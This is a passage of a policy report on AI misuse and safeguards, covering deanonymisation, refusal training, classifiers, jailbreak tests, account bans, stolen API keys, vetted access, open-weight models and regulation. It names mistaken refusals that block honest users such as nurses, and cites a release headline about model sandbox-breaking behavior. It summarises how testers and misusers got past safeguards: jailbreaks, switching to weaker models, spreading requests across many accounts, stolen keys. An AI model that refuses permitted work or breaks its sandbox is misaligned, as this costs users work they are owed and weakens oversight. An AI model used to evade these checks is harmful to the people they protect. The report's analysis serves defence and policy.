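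Editing the text offers limited protection. When Wen and Li masked the names in a sample of interviews that models had previously identified, 85% were still identified by at least one model. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones cut the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but an interview with false details is of little use to a researcher. Tools that rewrite text to disguise its author had a negligible effect in tests on chatbot conversations, according to *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026).

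Rules for surveillance vendors mostly concern hacking tools and finished products. The EU requires a licence to export many surveillance systems. In 2021 the United States put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on a trade blacklist, and a 2023 presidential order barred federal agencies from using spyware that posed serious risks to security or human rights. That order defined spyware as software that gains remote access to a device, so it would not cover a platform that only sorts public posts, as S2T's pilot did. Purchasing rules could cover such platforms, but they influence only vendors who want to sell to the buyers bound by them.

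Export licences would probably have done little to stop Lakana 360. The consultant appears to have built it inside Mali with a subscription to a general-purpose model, so no finished surveillance product had to cross a border. The main outside control was the AI company's rules, which the company enforced too late.

### Telling an investigator from a stalker

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits surveillance and profiling without consent, but applying it means guessing why a user wants to find someone. A journalist may want to know who runs an anonymous account that spreads false stories, and a woman may want to check whether a violent former partner has moved to her town. A stalker can ask for the same kind of search in the same words. These users differ in their relationship to the person and in what they do afterwards, but a provider usually sees neither.

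Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can detect when someone uses a model to identify anonymous people, because the work consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which honest users also do. A model may also identify someone without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models anonymous records and a second source that contained matching clues. When the user requested only an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced such linking but made them worse at the task.

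Privacy instructions also work unevenly. In Wen and Li's tests, such an instruction reduced the average success rate from 75% to 22%, but one model still named somebody in 139 of 143 cases and another never did. In 37% of the cases where models withheld a name, they had already found it in their searches. A provider that checks only the final answer would miss these cases. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude refused explicit requests from state surveillance units in Iran to profile people, but helped them write much of the software for doing so.

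Chatbots that refused every question about tracking would harm victims of abuse, who may need to know how a partner is following them. *Same violence, different answer* cites an expert review of four models, which found that most of their answers about abuse through technology were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. Critical safety warnings were missing from 60% of the answers, so chatbots need to give victims better help.

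Providers could focus on requests for a private person's home address or current whereabouts, and on users who repeatedly ask about the same private person. Few honest users need a chatbot for this, since lawyers and licensed investigators have other ways to find people. A stalker could still use an open-weight model, but he would often need to buy the address from a data broker, and laws can restrict those sales.

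## Safeguards on models that companies host

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse harmful requests, check each request and answer with a classifier, and review what an account does over weeks. It can also close the account, warn other companies, and reserve some abilities for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Companies combine these safeguards because each one misses things that another may catch, but even together they leave gaps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, found in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) that no current system was immune to misuse and that safeguards need constant, costly upkeep.

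### Training a model to refuse

A language model first learns from a vast amount of text, some of it dangerous. Its developer then trains it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. If refusals of harmful requests get high ratings, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Because the model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden questions, it may refuse one request and answer another that differs by a few words.

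The model usually can't check who the user is or what they intend. People trying to get around a safeguard generally disguise their purpose, split up the task or try again somewhere else.

Mistaken refusals hinder honest users. A nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal may get a warning instead of an answer. Rescorla points out that such refusals encourage people to ask again. Once honest users have that habit, a repeated request is a weaker sign of bad intent.

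### Outside tests of chatbots

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) reports the first results of a benchmark on terrorist uses of AI. The watchdog put almost 2,500 single questions to 27 models. Around a third of the answers gave usable help that a web search would not easily find. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content, so counting refusals by an answer's first sentence would make a model look safer than it is.

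The models' compliance also depended on the purpose users stated, ranging from 17% to 42% of requests for the same technical content. The models refused about 80% of questions on explosives but only about a third of those on some other weapons, which suggests that developers had trained them mainly on the most obvious threats.

These results are a poor guide to the chatbots most people use. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, a fuller account of the benchmark, only four of the 27 models were closed. Two others were open-weight models that someone had deliberately stripped of safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Assuming every model answered the same number of questions, leaving out those two would lower the share of answers that were not full refusals from 43% to about 39%. Claude was among the safest models tested.

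The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that an October round of tests covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) explains that a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This standard is so strict that a model that gave such an answer to one in every 500 mass-casualty questions, on average, would have a 63% chance of failing a test with 500 of them. The standard makes sense for attacks that could kill many people, but a failure doesn't show that a model usually helps.

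Other tests found large differences between companies. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that ten chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses, and that Perplexity helped every time while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) held longer conversations with four consumer chatbots about harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. Roughly one attempt in three ended with harmful content. When they put the same request to all four, Claude refused every version and Gemini supplied the content.

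GAO's investigators were more persistent, and no company's safeguards stopped them. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, and GAO published the results in November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. Two of the chatbots produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for attacks on the electricity grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours to create. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

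In every GAO test, the platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards each time. The tests therefore show that a determined person could get a plan, but they do not measure how often an ordinary person would. GAO says the information was not new and that the chatbots saved weeks or months of assembling it. This saving is an estimate, because GAO had no comparison group working without AI.

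All of these tests reward refusal, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also gives credit for answering harmless requests on the same subjects. The index gives refusals more weight and covers only harmful requests that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. That narrow scope makes scoring easier, but it leaves out the dual-use questions on which companies most need to improve.

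### What classifiers add

When a classifier flags a request or an answer, the company can block the exchange or hand it to a weaker model. Anthropic uses a weaker model as the fallback for Claude Fable, its most capable generally available model. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics instead. The company set the safeguards cautiously, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

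A company can update a classifier quickly when it discovers a new kind of misuse, because the classifier is separate from the main model. After Anthropic found people who had used Claude to develop rockets and drones, it added classifiers for powerful explosives and weapons development. But a classifier catches only what its makers designed it to catch, which is why the toxin researchers' work mostly got through.

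Developers and AISI both have evidence that safeguards have become harder to defeat. In early 2025 Anthropic tested an early set of classifiers against 10,000 artificial attempts to extract dangerous answers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing use by about 24%, though later versions add much less. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared how well two models released six months apart resisted universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work for almost any harmful request in a field. Expert testers took about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

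Seven hours is only a day's work for an expert, and people can share a method once someone has found it. The delay still helps, because it gives the company time to notice the blocked attempts and close the account.

A long search that finds no universal jailbreak is only limited evidence that a model's safeguards will hold. *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (nextgengadgetsai, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that testers inside and outside the company had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Within weeks, the US government imposed export controls because of a technique for getting past the model's safeguards. The technique may not have been universal, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier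 blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, so it can't be applied to undiscovered ones.

Strong classifiers also lead people to switch models, as the researcher who studied how an animal virus adapts to mammals did. Anthropic also says that Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. The virus researcher had to use Anthropic's weakest models, and so lost a good deal of capability. Zhipu probably lost less, since a rival's best model may be nearly as capable. A company's safeguards on its best model therefore achieve more if its competitors protect theirs equally well.

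### Why most alarms are false

Filters have the same problem as reports to the police: malicious users are so rare that most alarms concern honest people. Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. A service with 10 million users would have 100 malicious ones, and the filter would flag 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 honest users:

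*honest users flagged for each malicious one = (99,999 × 0.001) ÷ (1 × 0.95) ≈ 105*

Fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be malicious. Catching all 100 malicious users instead of 95 would barely change this, since about 100 innocent users would still be flagged for every malicious one. Halving the rate of false alarms would halve that ratio.

If almost every blocked request is harmless, a developer can remove most blocks and still stop nearly all the dangerous requests. Anthropic could therefore remove many blocks without necessarily giving up much protection. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In November, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting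 and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic described its safeguards as equally strong. These figures count only blocks, so to judge whether protection weakened, outsiders would also need to know how many harmful requests got through before and after each change.

False alarms affect more users than the rate per request suggests. Someone who sends 1,000 requests a year through a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of them has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A toxicologist will also set off a chemical weapons filter far more often than a poet will. Customers can't adjust the filter, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns companies that they depend on safeguards they don't operate. A security team responding to an attack may suddenly be switched to a weaker model.

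A company can reasonably block a doubtful answer after one flag, because a mistake does the user little harm. Closing an account requires more evidence, and reporting someone to the police requires more still. Human reviewers could provide some of that evidence by checking flagged users. If they spent ten minutes on each of the 10,095 flagged users, the work would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year for one person. If they cleared 99% of the honest users and recognised 90% of the malicious ones, about 100 honest and 85 malicious users would remain. The list would be far more accurate, but the reviewers would have wrongly cleared about ten malicious users.

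### Reviewing accounts over time

As with the fake dating apps, a record of an account's activity can reveal a purpose that no single message does. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price enquiries, supplier lists and tender documents, which all look like ordinary office work. Anthropic could tell only from the whole record that the manager was trying to get goods past European trade controls, probably for Russian government and defence customers.

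Reviewing one account by itself can also miss misuse. A small freelance team in Russia, which Anthropic doesn't consider a state body, used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Investigators linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work.

Resellers make account histories even harder to interpret. One account in Anthropic's biological cases relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. A pattern across those messages might come from one dangerous user or from several harmless ones.

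Account review also requires the company to keep records, and some customers have good reasons to object. A law firm or hospital may pay for a service that stores none of its messages. The platform that gave virologists access to AI models used such a service to hide their questions. Anthropic argues that providers need at least basic records to detect misuse of their models' most advanced biological abilities. A narrow rule could limit the loss of privacy. For example, companies could keep records only for those abilities and delete them after a fixed period unless a classifier has flagged them.

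### Bans and warnings to other companies

A ban stops an operation only until its operators regain access. The person behind the virologists' platform returned using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Larger operators keep accounts in reserve. Anthropic says that when it banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

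Spreading requests across many accounts also makes each account look harmless. By Anthropic's count, another Chinese developer, Moonshot, sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, no more than an ordinary customer might send. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a network and ban all of its accounts together.

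Bans can also come too late. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. By the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

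Companies can make it harder for malicious users to switch providers by warning each other. The studio that ran the fake dating apps used one company's model for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies, so each provider had evidence of only part of the scheme. Anthropic passed its findings to the others. But if one company wrongly bans a researcher and its competitors act on the warning, the researcher could lose several services at once. Companies that share warnings should therefore also share corrections and let people appeal.

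### Stolen and resold access

Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password and bills usage to the owner's account. Criminals steal these keys from careless or hacked customers. They can resell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity looks like the owner's. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties worked for a month using only stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the cases Anthropic describes, the thieves took keys from its customers without breaking into its own systems.

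Brokers sell stolen keys to unauthorised resellers, who switch to a new key when the old one stops working. Some of the resellers' customers live in countries where the AI company offers no service, and others want a discount. Customers may not get what they pay for. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' real Claude logins to sell to other resellers.

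Stolen API keys weaken almost every safeguard that depends on knowing the user. The account's history mostly reflects its legitimate owner's activity, an identity check verifies the owner rather than the thief, and a ban cuts off both. Refusal training and classifiers still work because they depend on the content of messages, not on who sent them. Customers can help by protecting API keys as carefully as other important passwords and by setting spending limits, which would also make theft less profitable.

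### Identity checks and vetted access

Anthropic can require a user to prove their identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It bans users who fail, which catches some resellers but also shuts out honest people who lack suitable documents or live in an unsupported country.

Vetted access goes further by giving approved users abilities that others can't have. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model, released in November. Fable has strong safeguards on hacking and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations that do beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Both versions cost the same.

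OpenAI launched a similar scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and approved defenders can use models that refuse less often. Anthropic says that other companies have taken comparable steps for biology.

Vetting users reduces the harm from false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 virologists among a service's 10 million users set off half of its false biology alarms. Moving them to a version for vetted users would halve the false biology alarms in the public version. The company could also block virology more strictly in the public version, because fewer of the remaining users would need help with it.

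It also makes some stolen keys more valuable. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside testers and trusted access programmes. So a company that has vetted an organisation still has to watch for strangers using that organisation's credentials.

### Can vetting do what classifiers cannot?

Because of the dual-use research it found, Anthropic argues that only vetted users should have access to its models' most advanced biological abilities. If a vaccine developer and a weapons programme ask for the same help in the same harmless terms, a classifier that reads only the text must block both or allow both. Telling them apart requires information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is, where they work and who oversees the research.

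The argument against relying on classifiers alone is convincing, but it doesn't show that vetting can detect bad intentions. The government scientist who sent the anthrax letters would probably have passed. Most of the researchers in Anthropic's own cases, who were working scientists, might also have passed if they had lived in countries the company serves. Vetting is better at excluding novices and impostors. It also makes users accountable, since someone who has given their name and employer takes a greater risk by misusing a model.

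Vetting gives AI companies a lot of power over research. A company could reject a scientist because of a vague suspicion, or because the scientist's employer competes with one of the company's partners, and the scientist might never learn why. It could also approve applicants too readily, since it earns money from every customer. Publishing approval rates, giving written reasons for decisions and allowing independent appeals would make both problems easier to detect.

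Applicants may also have to reveal unpublished plans to a company that could later compete with them. This is especially worrying for drug developers and security researchers, whose work loses value if others learn of it early. An outside body could reduce this exposure by checking each applicant's identity and safety arrangements, then telling the AI company only whether the applicant passed.

Even fair rules put small laboratories at a disadvantage. An application that takes 40 hours to complete works out at six minutes per researcher for a company with 400 researchers, but ten hours per researcher for a laboratory with four. Forrester expects restricted access and high costs to widen the gap between rich and poor organisations in cybersecurity. That could hurt small organisations with weak defences, which are among those that most need help.

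Foreign laboratories may be unable to apply at all. A rule based on country excludes ordinary civilian science as well as dangerous projects, and civilian science made up most of what Anthropic found at institutions linked to adversarial states. Such a rule may also push honest scientists towards the resellers that malicious users rely on. Small and foreign laboratories would have a better route if universities or national biosafety authorities issued a credential that several AI companies accepted. But companies would have to trust the issuer, which is hardest in the countries whose state weapons programmes worry them most.

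## Models anyone can download, and government rules on release

A host's safeguards don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine or a rented one, because the developer can't filter their requests or close their account. The developer can release a safer version later but can't make anyone switch to it. A downloaded model's only protection is what the developer trained into the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, warns that users can often reverse this training easily.

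The largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, as much as 47 high-end home graphics cards hold. Most users of such a model therefore rent computers or go through a company that hosts it, and that company could monitor them. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best AI within a year.

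### The lag behind closed models

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the date a closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so any single figure depends partly on when it was measured.

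The estimated lag between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Most of these estimates also count from the day a closed model was released, so they leave out any time its developer had it before then.

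Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the hacking ability of the best open-weight model of October 2026 with that of earlier closed models. In July, AISI had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also reported that month that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

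K3.1 Pro is much stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and offers only to approved organisations. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on one simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Each of K3.1 Pro's successes cost about $42, and it refused none of the tasks. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and nobody was defending the network. But the similar results suggest that an ability Anthropic had restricted was available to anyone about five months later.

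A five-month delay postpones harm and gives defenders time to prevent some of it. Suppose a new ability would lead to ten extra successful attacks a year once criminals had it. The delay would avoid about four attacks. If defenders used the time to protect half of the likely targets, they would also avoid about five attacks in every later year. Five months may be enough to repair widely used software, but it is too short to replace old hospital equipment or develop and stockpile a new vaccine. The delay therefore protects less against biological misuse than against hacking.

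### Building safety into the weights

A model that has never learned a subject may be harder to misuse than one trained to refuse to discuss it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training small language models from scratch on text stripped of material related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that contained those terms. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed.

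The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats, and in one test format they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The protection also held up when the researchers tried to teach the models the missing subject through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

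These models had 6.9 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 400 times as many. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology. The tests also measured only factual knowledge, which is just part of what an attacker needs. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later, such as from a web search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information that way gains less from the model. They also suggest that companies hosting a filtered model could keep the missing material in a separate database for trusted users.

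Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. The cuts therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by about a sixth. DeepSeek's open-weight model scored 85.7%, higher than the released K3.1 Pro.

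The two results are not directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training text from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology, because it draws on the same understanding of code that programmers need. Filtering looks more promising for specialised knowledge, such as virology, that most customers never use.

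### The case for open release

Researchers can examine and alter open-weight models in ways that providers of closed models would not allow. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study the effects of filtering. Users can also keep confidential data on their own computers and adapt the model to their work.

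Open-weight models also help push prices down. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Low prices help criminals too, but far more people use AI for honest work.

Outside the United States, independence may be the most persuasive reason for having models that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on phones with no signal. In June the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Customers who relied on them had no say, whereas nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded.

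Defenders also benefit from open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used one to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Defenders who run an open model also avoid the risk that a provider's classifier will mistake their work for an attack. The Hugging Face breach is a single incident, though, and doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers do.

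These arguments support some releases more strongly than others. A speech model or a plant disease model is of little use to criminals, so Mozilla's best examples don't show that developers should publish models that can attack a company network. The arguments about price, privacy and independence, however, also apply to the most capable models.

### The case against open release

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that a mistake is permanent. A company that hosts its model can correct a safeguard that fails, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a developer that publishes weights has to predict how people will misuse them for as long as copies exist. The harm from downloadable tools is already well established for sexual images made without consent, while most of the evidence on hacking comes from tests.

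*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Even a user who installed every update on the day it arrived would have been exposed. The test did not examine whether criminals were using models this way. Browser makers could respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

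Some people who have defended open models are reconsidering. In October 2026, so many serious software flaws became public that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says the hacking risks of AI models began to materialise that month, but he also sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working. The number of flaws found doesn't show whether open-weight or closed models found them, or how many attackers used them.

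Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, told The Next Web that the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly. He argues that a ransomware gang can adapt within a week but a hospital can't. This is a stronger argument for delaying a release than for banning it, because hospitals can use extra months to prepare. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted model for only 12 days before publishing the weights. AISI published its findings about a month after the weights came out, too late to influence the release.

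### What governments now ask for

Laws on DNA orders and intimate images apply regardless of which AI model someone used. The measures below concern AI developers more generally, and they differ in how far they cover misuse and downloadable models.

| Measure | What it asks for | Misuse by third parties | Open weights | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Reviews focus on hacking | Reportedly not covered so far | None, because it is voluntary |
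| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety plan from large developers, and incident reports | Yes, if the harm could be catastrophic | Yes, above a size threshold | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Yes, if the harm could be catastrophic | Yes, for large developers | State attorney general, with a new oversight office |
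| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful models | Yes | Yes for the most powerful; lighter duties for the rest | European Commission |
| House chairs' report, November 2026 | No Chinese open-weight models in federal contract work or sensitive infrastructure | Not by people outside those settings | Yes, these are its subject | None, because it only makes recommendations |
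| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Partly, through the alerts | Only if the developer signed | None |

### Early access or a licence?

The American order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its models from 12 June to 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing a competitor lose its best products for weeks, a company has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" review.

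No law makes a company wait for approval to release a model, and export controls are a separate, older power. But a formal licence normally comes with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the reviews work. Companies may therefore face the restrictions of a licence without its protections. Publishing the criteria and deadlines would help even if the reviews stay voluntary.

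The Next Web reports that the framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but so far does not cover open ones. But review before release matters more for open-weight models, because the government can order a provider to switch off a hosted model but can't recall published weights.

Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban that covered only American developers would have achieved little, because criminals would have used the strongest open-weight model, which is Chinese. By Raschka's measure, the best American model is almost three months behind it. Banning Americans from downloading Chinese models would be hard to enforce and would not affect criminals abroad.

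The House report addresses a different danger. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two committees worry that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash are coming to depend on Chinese models that would take years to replace. Limits on federal contractors may reduce that dependence, but they would not stop a ransomware gang from downloading the same models. The chairs also want the United States to build better open models. That could reduce reliance on China, but could also give malicious users another option unless the American developers tested their models more carefully.

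Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts could still help the companies that signed.

### Which models the laws reach

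California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The plan must cover whether a model could give expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form, so the law includes a version of the marginal-risk test. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it may exclude attacks that a criminal directs at every step.

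The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight models. Below the threshold, developers of free and open models have much lighter obligations, mainly about copyright and a public summary of the training data.

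Thresholds based on computing power can miss capable open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 58% of the European threshold and about 6% of California's. Yet the model was only a few months behind the best closed ones. The much larger Kimi K3 may have crossed the European threshold. The European rule is more adaptable because the European Commission can also designate a smaller model if its abilities justify it. A threshold based on tested abilities would reflect risk more directly, but developers would have to test every model that might meet it to find out whether the law applied.

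The laws also do little about people who alter a model after downloading it. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This protects small companies that adapt a model for their customers. But a malicious user can weaken a model's safeguards with far less computing power, and would probably ignore the duties anyway. The law therefore has to influence the original developer before release.

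California's penalties are modest, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California and the EU will both find it harder to collect from a foreign developer that has no office or paying customers in their territory.

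### Who pays for the harm

Victims can usually sue their attacker, but one who is abroad may be impossible to find, so some victims will try to sue the AI developer. California's law gives them no new right to sue, so they have to rely on ordinary rules such as negligence. The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting raise the question of how far a company's duty extends when it hosts the model and its staff have already seen warning signs. The developer of a downloaded model has no such warning, so a court would instead have to decide whether the developer acted carelessly when it published the model.

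A victim would also have to show that the model made a difference. Civil courts generally ask whether this is more likely than not. If a model raises attackers' chance of success from 2% to 3%, two of every three successful attacks would have succeeded without it, so the chance that it made the difference in any one case is a third. Without other evidence, a model would have to more than double the chance of success before a typical victim could win. A record of the attacker's conversations with the model might settle a particular case, but if the model was downloaded, the only copy may be on the attacker's computer.

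European law has become somewhat more favourable to victims. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People harmed by a defective product don't have to prove carelessness, and a company can't escape liability just because a third party's act also contributed to the harm. The victim still has to show a defect, and courts have yet to decide when a model that helps a criminal is defective. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university's model would probably be exempt, but a model whose weights a company publishes to attract paying customers might not be. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

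Liability also gives developers too little reason to be careful when an attack could do more damage than they can pay for. A developer with $1 billion in assets could pay at most 2% of the cost of an attack that did $50 billion of damage. Its owners would lose no more than if the damage were $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make them careful enough. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would have a reason to check a model before covering its release. But insurers would struggle to set a price, because nobody has measured the chance of such an attack.

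### Reporting incidents

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. New York gives them 72 hours. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

These laws will reveal little about everyday misuse. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic damage and dangerous behaviour by the model itself. The use of Claude to extort 17 organisations would probably not have met it, and neither would the fake dating apps. The public knows about those cases because Anthropic chose to publish them. Requiring companies to publish yearly totals of banned accounts, sorted by type of misuse, would give governments a better basis for comparing them,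 with little loss of privacy for users.

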